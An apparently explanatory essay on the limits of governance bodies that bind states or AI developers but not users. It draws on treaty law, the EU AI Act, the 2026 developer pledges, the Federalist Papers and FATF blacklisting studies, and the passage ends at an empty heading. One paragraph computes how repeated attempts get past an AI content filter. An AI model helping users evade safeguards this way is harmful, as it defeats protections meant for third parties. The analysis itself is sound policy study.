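# How far governance bodies can enforce rules when they bind states or AI developers but not users

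## Who is bound, who is not, and how a rule travels between them

Many organisations make rules to change the behaviour of people and businesses they cannot command. A treaty organisation binds the states that join it, and an industry body binds the firms that sign up, but neither can give orders to a chemist, an airline or a chatbot user. Each has to rely on its members to control everyone else. How well this works is an old question in international affairs, and it has become pressing in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), where several recent agreements bind the companies that build AI models but not the people who use them.

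A governing body is the organisation that makes the rules, whether a treaty organisation, a regulator or an industry consortium. A member is a state or firm that the rules bind directly. A user is a person or organisation that uses a product but is not bound by the rules.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows in its simplest form how a treaty that binds states can reach individuals through national law. Its prohibitions address states, so a private chemist, who is not a party to the treaty, cannot breach it. Article VII, which the US government reprints in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, requires each member state to pass criminal laws that prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and organisations) on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do. Those laws must also apply to the state's nationals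 abroad. Each state must set up a National Authority as its point of contact and inform the treaty's organisation of the laws it has passed. A private chemist who makes nerve agent therefore answers to a national prosecutor and court.

The rule addresses the state, but it is supposed to change the chemist's conduct. If a rule targets the conduct of the party it addresses, enforcement means getting that party to obey. If it targets someone else's conduct, the party it addresses must obey and also succeed in making the other party obey, which is a harder demand and much harder to check.

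A rule about AI may take four steps to reach users. A governing body agrees on the rule with its member states. A state turns it into law for firms. A firm that supplies an AI model passes it on to the businesses that build on the model, and those businesses apply it to their customers. The states and firms in between are intermediaries, parties through which the body governs people it cannot command. The rule changes form at each step, from a treaty obligation to a statute, then to a contract and a set of instructions, and finally to terms of service and a filter that refuses certain requests. Each step can also fail in its own way. A parliament may never pass the law, or may pass it and hire nobody to apply it. A firm may publish a prohibition and never check what its customers do. Customers can lie about what they want the product for.

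### Treaty bodies, regulators and consortia

Not every arrangement has all four links, and where the chain begins depends on the form of the governing body.

A treaty body works through its member states. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency through which 193 states agree on standards for air travel. Its public guidance describes carrying out those standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities", and it sends people with complaints about airlines or airports to the national authority concerned. In May 2021, Belarus apparently forced a Ryanair flight from Greece to Lithuania to land in Minsk, where several passengers, including an opposition journalist, had to leave the aircraft. The incident showed the limits of relying on states to control others, because the suspected offender was itself a member. UN News' *5 things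 you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* explained that week that ICAO could call an urgent meeting of its council but could not close Belarusian airspace or impose any other sanction. The threat of penalties came instead from European Union leaders, who announced economic sanctions and plans to ban Belarusian airlines from European airspace and airports.

Regulators can bind firms directly. The main example for AI is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation. According to the July 2026 text reprinted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the Act covers any supplier that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the supplier is based. It also covers organisations inside the EU that use AI systems, and organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. Public authorities can act against these firms without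 first persuading a foreign government to legislate. The European Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems, and national authorities supervise most of the organisations that use them.

A consortium also begins with firms, but its members bind themselves by contract or pledge. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with other large AI companies on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that they modelled the body on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, and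 that they had first wanted federal oversight but did not get it because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The founders had not yet set out what it could do to a company that broke the standards.

Pledges bind developers even more loosely. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls, outside assessment and a board-level committee to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. The pledge covers the companies' own conduct, and for people who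 misuse the models, Trump pointed to the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December 2026) reports that Microsoft and several of the same companies made a newer set of pledges, the ten Dumfries House Principles.

The forms can overlap. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but it supplements a binding law, the AI Act, and companies sign it partly to satisfy the regulator. It is unclear how much legal protection signing gives them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that following the code creates a presumption that a company complies with the Act. The preamble to the amending regulation of July 2026, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, denies that codes of practice have this effect, though it still allows suppliers to rely on an approved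 code. The preamble carries more weight because it is the legislators' own wording.

### Developer, deployer and user

A developer is a firm that trains and supplies an AI model. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own service or business. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Klarna, a payments company whose assistant runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the developer, Klarna is the deployer, and the shopper who asks the assistant about a refund is the user. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds the recipient, who feels the effects of an AI system but had no part in producing them, such as a loan applicant whom a bank's model turns down.

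The EU's AI Act divides the chain differently. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online text of the Act, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, for money or free. That includes both the developer and a company that licenses a model, builds a medical product around it and sells the product under its own brand. A "deployer" is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as the hospital that buys the medical product. In the vocabulary used above, the product company and the hospital are both deployers. Reed and colleagues find the Act's terms unhelpful for much the same reason, and use "user" for the party that the Act calls a deployer.

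The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses an AI system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". A separate clause on scope repeats the exclusion for individuals, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change the definition. The Act therefore places no deployer duties on people who use AI privately, and they make up a large part of chatbot users.

One of those amendments bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The text on EUR-Lex prohibits supplying a system built for that purpose, or one whose design makes such images a foreseeable and repeatable result if it lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban on use applies only to deployers who use a system to make such images. A man who makes one of a neighbour for his own purposes is not a deployer under the Act's definition. National criminal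 law may well apply to him, but the AI Act can affect his conduct only through whatever safeguards the supplier has built in.

Rules pass from supplier to deployer largely through documents. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, a class that covers fields such as education and the administration of justice. Suppliers of these systems must provide "instructions for use", which tell the deployer what the system is for and how to use it properly. Contracts and terms of service serve a similar purpose. But Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 under which a supplier of a general-purpose system cannot avoid the high-risk class through a disclaimer in its terms of service if its other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

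Duties can also move down the chain. If a company changes an existing system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, that company legally becomes its provider. The original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in this way.

Knowledge passes less easily between developers, deployers and users. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, while users know their own purposes but may never have heard of the weaknesses. The deployers in between are often smaller and less expert than the developers. Nobody sees or controls the whole chain, so a law that puts every duty on one party makes that party answer for things it can neither know nor prevent. This is a reason not to bind developers alone,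 but only for conduct whose harm depends on its context. Some output is unacceptable whoever asks for it, and for that kind Gardhouse and colleagues think a restriction in the model itself is more reliable than a separate safeguard in each product built on it.

### Enforcement reach and the enforcement gap

A rule's enforcement reach is the share of the conduct it targets that the governing body can actually change, directly or through its members. The enforcement gap is the targeted conduct that no one bound by the rule can or will stop.

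When a rule has to pass through several parties, a first estimate of reach is a product. Let *s* be the share of all use that members supply, *m* the share of that supply which comes under members that implement the rule, and *c* the share of forbidden uses that the implementing firms stop. Then

reach = *s* × *m* × *c*.

In a hypothetical case, members supply 90% of use, 80% of that supply is under members that implement the rule, and implementing firms stop 95% of forbidden uses. Reach is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, or about 68%. Out of 1,000 attempts at a forbidden use, 100 go to suppliers outside the arrangement, and 180 go to suppliers under members that accepted the rule but did not implement it. The remaining 720 go to firms that apply the rule, which stop 684 and miss 36.

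The combined result is mediocre, even though each of the three figures looks respectable. Full implementation would help more than perfect filters. If every member implemented the rule with the current filters, 171 more attempts would fail and reach would rise to 85.5%. Perfect filters at the firms that already implement the rule would stop only 36 more.

Even 68% is too high wherever people can choose between suppliers. The multiplication is accurate only if forbidden uses are spread across suppliers in the same proportions as ordinary use, and if a person whom one supplier refuses then gives up. But someone who plans a forbidden use has good reason to start with the laxest supplier, and someone who is refused can look for a laxer one. If half of the 684 people whom the firms stopped turn to an outside supplier that serves them, reach falls to about 34%. If all of them do, it falls to zero,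 although *s*, *m* and *c* as first measured have not changed.

A user can also get past a rule by trying repeatedly with the same supplier. If a filter misses 5% of attempts, a person who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of getting through at least once, since the chance of being blocked every time is 0.95^14, or about 0.49. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which no longer holds if the firm closes an account after the second refusal. Firms therefore have a reason to monitor accounts as well as single requests.

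The simple product may be roughly right for careless or curious users, because most of them won't look for another route. For determined users, the result depends on the least restricted route. How far the rule's reach falls depends on how hard that route is to use and how good it is, and open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, may make it easy. The standard for success also depends on the kind of harm. Stopping two attempts in three is a good result for a rule against a common nuisance, but a rule against helping people make nerve agent has failed if one capable person gets through.

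There are three competing views of what a governing body can do when its rules don't bind users. The first is that rules can be enforced only through authority over individuals, so a body that commands only states or firms will always depend on their goodwill. The second is that a body can hold its members to the rules without force, by excluding violators from the benefits of membership or trade and by helping members that lack the means to comply. The third is that binding the supplier is enough, because users can do only what the product allows.

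Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact, each of which corresponds to a number in the invented example: whether members carry out decisions they could ignore, whether a bound firm can control the people who use its product, and how much use falls outside the arrangement.

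## The view that only authority over individuals can enforce a rule

The classic case for this view dates from the campaign for the US Constitution. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, Congress could demand money and soldiers from the thirteen states but could not tax or conscript their citizens. Alexander Hamilton, who wanted a stronger national government, argued in the newspaper essay *The Federalist 15* in December 1787 that this arrangement could never work. He said the Confederation's basic fault was that it made laws for governments instead of for the people they governed.

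### Hamilton's argument

Hamilton argued that a law must carry a penalty for disobedience, because a command without one is only advice. He thought a penalty could be imposed either by courts and their officers or by an army. Courts can pass sentence on a person or a state. An officer can arrest a person, but if a state resists, only an army can carry out the sentence. A body with authority only over its member states must therefore treat each breach as a reason for war or let it pass.

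None of this would matter if members obeyed willingly, and supporters of the Confederation had once promised that common interest would make them do so. Hamilton thought they had overlooked how groups behave. Members of an assembly share the blame for a bad decision, so each has less reputation to lose than a person acting alone. People who hold power also resent anyone who tries to control it. A state's leaders would therefore weigh every order from Congress against their state's immediate interests, without knowing the national circumstances behind it. Congress could carry out an important measure in full only if all thirteen states agreed to it. If each state independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, all thirteen would agree only about a quarter of the time (0.9^13 ≈ 0.25).

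Hamilton concluded that Congress's requisitions, its formal demands on the states, were laws in theory but in practice "mere recommendations, which the States observe or disregard at their option". His remedy was to extend the Union's authority to individual citizens. Congress already had such authority in a few fields, including piracy, the post office and military trials, according to *Federalist No. 40*. But it had none over taxes or recruitment, on which everything else depended.

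He wrote that a league of states could be practicable if its treaty settled every detail in advance and left nothing to later discretion. He expected states to break such treaties when their interests changed, as the European powers had done earlier in the century, but he objected mainly to a body that keeps issuing new decisions to states after they have joined. An AI treaty with a fixed list of prohibitions would be a league in this sense, while one that let a council set new limits as models improved would be closer to the Confederation.

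### Force and evasion

Three days later, in *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton considered what would happen if Congress did use force. Congress would need a large standing army, which it could not afford. Several states would usually be in default at once, so they would have reason to band together, and a large state could win over its neighbours or call in a foreign power. The first such war would probably end the Union. He thought it more likely that nobody would fight and that the states that paid would start to copy those that did not.

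In *The Federalist 20*, Madison and Hamilton described a partial exception, the Dutch Republic. Its seven provinces owed contributions to a common treasury. The willing provinces paid first and then recovered the shortfall from the others, more than once "at the point of bayonet". They could do this because one province, Holland, was far richer and stronger than the rest. Among members of similar strength, each able to defend itself, the method would have been "utterly impracticable".

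A body with no army of its own may still coerce its members if one strong member uses force on its behalf. It can then enforce its rules only against members weaker than the enforcer, and only when the enforcer is willing. The weak constitution of the Dutch provinces also led their central assembly to break its own rules. Important decisions needed unanimity, but in emergencies the assembly acted without it, as when it concluded the peace of 1648 without Zeeland's consent. Madison and Hamilton feared that a body with too little legal power would either dissolve or seize powers it had not been given.

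*The Federalist 16* also contains an argument that applies even where nobody would consider using force, which makes it the most useful part of Hamilton's case today. Congress often could not tell whether a state was unable to pay or unwilling, and an unwilling state could always plead poverty. A legislature could also pass a law that looked like compliance but achieved little. If a federal law applied directly to citizens, however, state leaders who wanted to stop it would have to obstruct it openly, and they would need their own judges and public to go along with them. When a member does nothing, a rule that needs its help fails, but a self-executing rule stays in force.

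### What the states paid

Hamilton's evidence was the Confederation's finances. *Financial History* (2017) puts compliance with Congress's quotas at roughly 50% in 1781 and 1782. Federal officials sent the state governors accounts in 1786, which are reproduced in the online archive Documenting the American South. Congress had asked for $11,977,062 since September 1782 and was still owed $8,523,252, so the states had paid about 29%. This figure slightly understates their compliance, because the total appears to include the requisition for 1786, which the governors were only then receiving. The archive's copy of that requisition puts it at $3,777,062. Without it, Congress had asked for $8.2 million and the states had paid about 42%.

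Even at the higher figure, Congress could barely function. From the end of 1783 to the middle of 1786, its receipts in coin exceeded the ordinary costs of government by only $39,032, and it had to pay its foreign debts from that surplus. According to *The Rise of the Righteous Anger* (Johnson, 2005), Congress demanded $3.8 million in the requisition of 1786 and collected $663.

Some states ignored the demands and others sent them back with requests for changes, Johnson writes, while New Jersey refused outright because its residents already paid duties on goods that came through New York and Philadelphia. A committee of Congress, whose report is also in Documenting the American South, complained that some states wanted to pay in paper money, which was useless for foreign debts. As early as 1781, Congress had asked the states for power to levy its own 5% duty on imports, as the Journal of the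 American Revolution's *Coercive Powers Amendment* (2015) recounts, but it never obtained the required consent of every state.

Sobel (1999), in *In Defense of the Articles of Confederation and the Contribution Mechanism*, disputes that this was a poor record, finding that Congress had collected from the states at a higher rate than either the states or the new federal government collected their own taxes. *State Redemption of the Continental Dollar, 1779-1790* finds that from 1781 to 1789 the states as a group were also ahead of Congress's schedule for retiring the paper dollars it had issued during the war, although individual states varied considerably.

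The political scientist Keith Dougherty has studied why the states paid as much as they did. *The History of State Compliance* (Dougherty, 2000) found that the states became more able to raise money after the war but less willing to hand it over, which supports Hamilton's suspicion about pleas of poverty. Yet they also paid more than simple self-interest predicts. Every state benefits from a national army whether or not it contributes, so in theory only the state with the most to gain should pay. In *State Contributions and Private Interests*, Dougherty looked for local benefits that might explain the difference. He found that states were more likely to fill their quotas when the Continental army was nearby and when their citizens held more of the public debt. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) used requisitions for troops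 and likewise found, with one caveat, that states contributed when the army protected their own interests. In *Defending the Articles of Confederation* (2001), a reply to Sobel, Dougherty accepted that the states had contributed "sizeable resources" but maintained that the design was deficient.

These findings support Hamilton's claim that members judge orders by their own interest. They count against his stronger suggestion that an order without a penalty will hardly be carried out at all, since states did pay when it suited them. The findings also suggest that a body might change what suits its members by granting or withholding benefits, an option missing from Hamilton's choice between courts and armies.

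### Direct effect and state liability in the European Union

The European Union is the strongest modern example of Hamilton's remedy. It has no army to use against its member states, and relies heavily on their own courts to apply its law. This system grew out of a 1963 judgment by the European Court of Justice. Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged it a duty of 8%, up from 3%. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community forbade members to raise duties on one another's goods, but the Dutch government argued that a company could not enforce a treaty between states. The Court held that it could, because the prohibition was clear and unconditional and needed no further national legislation. Under this principle, called direct effect, individuals can rely on an international body's rule in national courts.

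Hamilton wanted a central government that could act against citizens who disobeyed it. In *Van Gend en Loos*, a private company instead took the Dutch government to a Dutch court for breaking a rule. This undermines the view that a state either obeys as a whole or has to be coerced, because Dutch judges could order the customs officials who broke the rule to comply. To keep breaking it, the government would have had to defy its own judges, which is the open resistance that Hamilton expected to be rare.

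Direct effect is weaker where the EU legislates by directive. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve and leaves each to write the necessary law, so it is the kind of order to members that Hamilton distrusted. In *Marshall* (1986) the Court held that people can rely on a directive against the state, but that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private party. Helen Marshall won because her employer, a health authority, was a public body. It had dismissed her at 62 under a policy that set a lower retirement age for women than for men.

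Paola Faccini Dori signed up for an English correspondence course at Milan's central railway station and then changed her mind. A European directive gave consumers in her position a right to withdraw, but Italy had not yet turned it into national law. In 1994, she could not use the directive against the seller because it was a private company, so Italy's inaction protected the company from the rule.

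The Court had already made states liable for such inaction in *Francovich* (1991), after Italy failed to implement a directive that protected workers' unpaid wages when their employer became insolvent. It ruled that a state must compensate people for their loss if the directive was meant to give them rights, its text shows what those rights are, and the state's failure caused the loss. Later judgments added that the breach must be sufficiently serious, a test that a complete failure to implement a directive on time always meets. State liability gives governments a reason to legislate and compensates people harmed by the delay, but it does not bind the private seller or employer, who can carry on as before until the national law takes effect.

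An EU regulation avoids this gap because it applies to private parties without national legislation. The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds developers even if a national parliament does nothing. States can still quietly weaken the Act by leaving their supervisory authorities without staff. A regulation can also bind private users, but the Act's legislators chose to exempt personal use.

Few treaty bodies could copy this system, because it depends on national judges accepting the body's rules as law in their courts and on governments obeying those judges. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a prosecutor may be unable to charge a chemist until the state has passed its own law.

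### Commanding citizens but not states in the United States

The United States adopted Hamilton's remedy and later added a rule that the EU does not have. Under this rule, Congress may command individuals but not order state governments to regulate on its behalf. The Supreme Court applied it in *New York v. United States* (1992), a dispute about radioactive waste. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a federal requirement that local police chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it held that Congress could not forbid states to legalise sports betting, although Congress could regulate the betting itself.

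The Court defended the rule partly on grounds of accountability, arguing that voters may blame the wrong government if Congress can make states do its regulating. *The Political Economy of Cooperative Federalism* (1998), an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects that this happens whenever one government works through another, including when it pays for the service. In the late 1940s, a federal welfare agency wanted Massachusetts to stop using part-time local politicians to run public assistance. It kept silent and let the state's welfare agency warn the legislature that federal money was at risk. When taxpayers complained, each agency could blame the other. Similar confusion is likely in AI. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user may have no way to tell whether the refusal comes from a law, the developer or the deployer.

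The Federalists, who supported the Constitution, probably did not mean to forbid commands to states. *The Political Economy of Cooperative Federalism* finds that neither the text nor the debates over its ratification addresses whether Congress can make state officials regulate private people. The Federalists distrusted state officials and wanted federal ones to do the work. Most of their Anti-Federalist opponents preferred a mixed system in which Congress would first send requisitions to the states and tax individuals only if the states refused. In *The Federalist 36*, Hamilton predicted that the states would have "a powerful motive for exertion" once they knew that the Union could collect the money without them. On this reading, a governing body may not often need to use its authority over individuals, because members that want to keep their role will cooperate.

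Legal authority over individuals is not enough without officials to apply it. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), Justice Joseph Story wrote that the states could not be compelled to enforce the Constitution's clause on returning people who had escaped slavery. Several northern states then forbade their officials to help with recaptures, and in 1850 Congress gave the work to federal commissioners. Even with direct authority, the government sometimes needed armed force. Congress taxed whiskey in 1791, on Hamilton's own proposal. Three years later, distillers in western Pennsylvania resisted the tax violently, and President Washington called out nearly 13,000 militiamen.

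### When the members are firms

Hamilton's claim that only an army can coerce a collective body fails for firms. A court can fine a company, freeze its accounts or take its product off the market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the supplier of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A state can defy a court because it controls the police and bailiffs who would have to carry out the judgment. A firm has no such protection in a country where it keeps staff or assets. If it keeps everything abroad, the regulator needs help from another government or has to threaten the firm's access to the market.

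His other claims apply to firms with little change. A developer will judge a rule by its own commercial interest, and one that says it cannot make a safeguard more reliable is much like a state that pleaded poverty in 1786. But Congress had no good way to check a state's excuses, whereas the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from suppliers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

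The argument still mostly holds for treaty bodies. If an AI treaty required states to regulate the developers on their territory, a government that did little could say that it lacked the experts. The treaty body could seldom prove bad faith and could not seize the government's assets. A treaty that included both the United States and China would also lack a dominant member able to coerce the others, as Holland could, because neither country could coerce the other without unacceptable harm to itself.

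Because the members of a developer consortium are firms, they could sign a contract with fixed penalties and let an ordinary court enforce it, which a treaty body cannot do. The pledges of 2026 are not contracts of this kind. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities came with no announced penalty, so it is a recommendation in Hamilton's sense. The planned standards body will also issue recommendations, unless its founders agree on a sanction that outweighs what a member gains by disobeying.

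Hamilton's argument is much weaker against a public regulator of developers, at least until the developer has to enforce the rule on someone else. The regulator can order a company to install a safeguard and fine it for refusing. But the developer has no court or police to use against users. It can only refuse their requests or close their accounts.

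## The view that members can be held by exclusion or help, without force

Refusing to deal with someone can be a serious penalty. A bank that other banks will not pay has strong reasons to change its conduct, even if nobody is arrested. Other members break a rule because they lack the means to follow it, and money and advice may do more for them than any penalty. Legal scholars have argued separately for exclusion and for help, and both arguments imply that a governing body can get its members to follow rules without having power over individuals.

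### Enforcement by exclusion

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that law can be enforced without physical force, and by outsiders rather than the legal system's own officials. Outsiders can do this by "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership", which Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting. The paper responds to the old complaint that international law is not really law because nobody can enforce it. Hathaway and Shapiro trace this complaint to the assumption that law must work as it does inside a modern state, where the system's own officials enforce the rules and can use physical force to do so.

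They call enforcement internal if the body's own officials carry it out and external if the body relies on others, usually states. Either kind can work with or without force, which gives four combinations.

| | The body's own officials act | Others act |
|---|---|---|
| **With physical force** | Police arrest a thief | States fight with the UN Security Council's approval, as in the Korean War |
| **By exclusion** | The World Health Organization suspends the vote of a member that has not paid its dues | A member of the World Trade Organization retaliates against another that broke the rules |

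They argue that most enforcement of international law is external and non-violent. Their main example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members agree to limit tariffs and other barriers to trade. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a case, and the accused state has to submit to the procedure. If it loses and still does not comply, the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body can authorise the injured state to withdraw trade benefits from it, up to an approved amount. The WTO only lifts the offender's normal legal protection against retaliation, and does not itself collect a fine or impose a tariff. The offender is still worse off for disobeying, so the ruling is more than a recommendation in Hamilton's sense.

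Exclusion is an old way to enforce rules. Medieval Iceland had courts but no king or police, and when a court declared a man an outlaw, nobody was allowed to help him. The medieval Catholic Church would not itself inflict most physical punishments, but it could excommunicate an offender and forbid his neighbours to talk, eat or do business with him. But force often backed these penalties. Anyone could kill a full outlaw, and an English bishop could ask the royal government to imprison a person who had stayed excommunicated for forty days. These cases show that a body can enforce rules without using force itself, but they are weaker evidence that exclusion works when nobody is prepared to use force.

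### What exclusion needs

Exclusion works only if members have a benefit they can withhold. Trade and postal agreements provide one automatically, because members can stop giving the agreed treatment to a state that breaks the rules. Environmental treaties usually don't provide one. For example, nobody can withhold the ozone layer's protection from a single country, and releasing more ozone-destroying gas in retaliation would harm everyone.

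The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, avoids this problem by attaching a separate benefit to membership. It limits how much of these substances each member may produce and consume. As Hathaway and Shapiro explain, members may trade certain substances only with other members, so a country that stays out loses suppliers and customers. Members can also suspend the trading rights of a state that breaks its limits, and all of them must then stop trading those substances with it.

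Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, partly because of its trade limits and partly because a fund helped developing countries pay for substitutes. Some factories still broke the rules. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising for several years, although governments had reported almost no production since 2010. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The threat of losing trade can make a government take the treaty seriously, but the government still has to find the factories that violate it.

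Members must also be willing to do the excluding, and they usually lose something by it. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over restrictions on internet gambling sites operating from the island. An arbitrator allowed it to suspend intellectual property obligations to the United States worth $21 million a year, a small fraction of what it had asked for. When Hathaway and Shapiro wrote, Antigua had not used this permission. The United States took 23.5% of its exports, supplied 58.2% of its imports and provided the region's security, so Antigua stood to lose far more than it could gain.

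Hathaway and Shapiro suggest bringing in other members where the injured state is too weak to act alone, and making participation compulsory where members are reluctant. But compulsory participation needs more agreement. The Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo on South Africa in 1963 and made it mandatory only in 1977. Britain and France, which objected to punitive sanctions, abstained in 1963. A very important member is hard to exclude under any procedure because everyone else loses what it contributes, so exclusion favours the strong, much as force did in the Dutch Republic.

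Exclusion works only if the target needs what the members withhold. Burma under military rule was already so isolated that other states had few benefits left to withdraw. A larger group can usually withhold more, so these schemes may need a minimum number of participants to work. A country that makes its own chips and trains its own models would lose less by being excluded from AI trade than one that imports both.

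Exclusion is also more reliable when the members supply the benefit than when the benefit is permission to act. If other countries stop buying a state's goods, the state cannot reverse their decision. But the main treaty on pollution from ships requires a port to forbid a dangerously substandard tanker from sailing, and if the crew cast off anyway, only force will stop them. Similarly, an AI developer can cut off a customer's access to a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not to one the customer has already downloaded.

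None of this works if the members cannot tell who broke the rule. Hathaway and Shapiro mention oil discharged at sea, which inspectors have long struggled to trace to a particular ship.

*The role of outcasting in the world order* (2018) objects that outcasting is hardly new, since lawyers have long known it as reprisals, self-help or countermeasures, and argues that such measures need international control. The first objection does little to weaken the theory. Hathaway and Shapiro are close to this view on control, because they also worry that too much retaliation could destroy the cooperation it should protect. They think this risk helps explain why most modern schemes require a ruling before anyone retaliates.

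Opinio Juris' *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* raises an objection that matters more for rules aimed at users, arguing that the theory of outcasting centres on states and fits other actors and informal standards poorly. The International Criminal Court, for instance, imprisons the individuals it convicts. The point about individuals is sound, because a treaty body can threaten a state's trade, but a private chemist or a chatbot user has no membership to lose.

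The standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning could expel a company that broke its rules, but expulsion would hurt the company only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership. Expelling one of the three founders might damage the body more than the company.

The point about informal standards is less convincing, because one of the best-known cases of enforcement by exclusion involves standards that are not legally binding.

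### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and its remit later grew to include terrorist financing. The standards call on states to make money laundering a crime and to require banks to check their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. The chain resembles the one for AI, because the Task Force addresses states, states regulate banks, and banks have to control customers who never agreed to the standards.

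Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe how the Task Force checks on a country. A team of about five experts in law, finance and law enforcement reviews the country's system and then visits for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks pass before the Task Force's members discuss the report, which gives the country time to comment and contest its ratings. The members, not the visiting team, have the final say.

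The Task Force publishes two lists three times a year. The grey list covers countries that have serious weaknesses but have committed to fixing them under closer monitoring. The blacklist covers those that have made too little progress and are not cooperating.

Grey-listing works through banks in other countries, which may demand more paperwork, lend less or close the accounts that the listed country's banks use to make foreign payments. The listing itself does not restrict any transaction. For countries on the blacklist, the Task Force can also ask governments to impose countermeasures. By late 2020 it had done so only against Iran and North Korea, according to *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020).

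The Task Force did not start out as an enforcer. Case-Ruchala and Nance write that in its early years members could not agree even on a list of countries with good systems, and relied on reviewing one another. In 2000 they began to name "non-cooperative" countries and territories, and listed 24 within about two years. By 2006 they had removed every name, and they then suspended the scheme, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund criticised it. The present system of lists dates from 2010.

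### Do the lists hurt?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that the lists work through the market. In this account, banks moved resources away from listed states, which made it more expensive to ignore the standards, and significantly more states passed laws against financing terrorism. Later researchers have mostly accepted that states changed their laws, but they disagree about whether banks punished the listed states.

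Morse's statistical evidence came from quarterly data on cross-border bank liabilities (mainly deposits and debt securities) from 2010 to 2015. Listing was associated with a fall of around 15% in these liabilities. But because of gaps in the economic data, the analysis included only 10 of the 47 countries listed in those years. When Case-Ruchala and Nance added the rest, raising the number of observations from 656 to 2,680, the effect disappeared. They also found no effect on portfolio investment.

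To use the full sample, they had to leave out controls such as inflation and economic growth. This weakens the test, but dropping the same controls from the small sample had hardly changed Morse's result. They later filled in the missing figures statistically, repeated the test and again found no effect.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a very large effect. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was grey-listed. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows, such as bank loans and trade credit, each fell by 2.9–3.6% of GDP. The study covered 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies, from 2000 to 2017, and used lasso, a machine-learning method, to choose among the many other factors that might explain changes in investment. Kida and Paetzold also summarise an earlier study of payments between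 banks' customers, which found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before.

The most recent estimate is much smaller. Lagarda and Verastegui used data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and found that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Banks may react while an evaluation is under way, and countries with weak controls may attract less money anyway, so the study also looked for a sudden change when the Task Force published its decision. Inflows dropped by 1.2–1.4 percentage points then. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital, which fits the idea that exclusion works on those who need the benefit.

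This is probably the best estimate available, since it comes closest to separating the effect of the list from the effect of having weak controls. It suggests that being listed does reduce inflows, but only moderately. After a country left the list, only 40–70% of the lost inflow returned, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This partial recovery gives governments more reason to avoid being listed, but less reason to hurry to get off the list once they are on it.

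A threat can also change a government's behaviour if officials merely believe in it. Case-Ruchala and Nance suggest that people in the field may never have revised an old assumption that investors will flee. Banks have many other lists to consult and can buy risk profiles of individual customers, so they may learn little from a grey-listing. Other scholars credit the Task Force's influence to peer pressure and to its success in persuading officials that money laundering was an important problem. Nance had earlier found that the Task Force had less impact when it emphasised enforcement over producing and sharing knowledge.

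### Laws passed and results achieved

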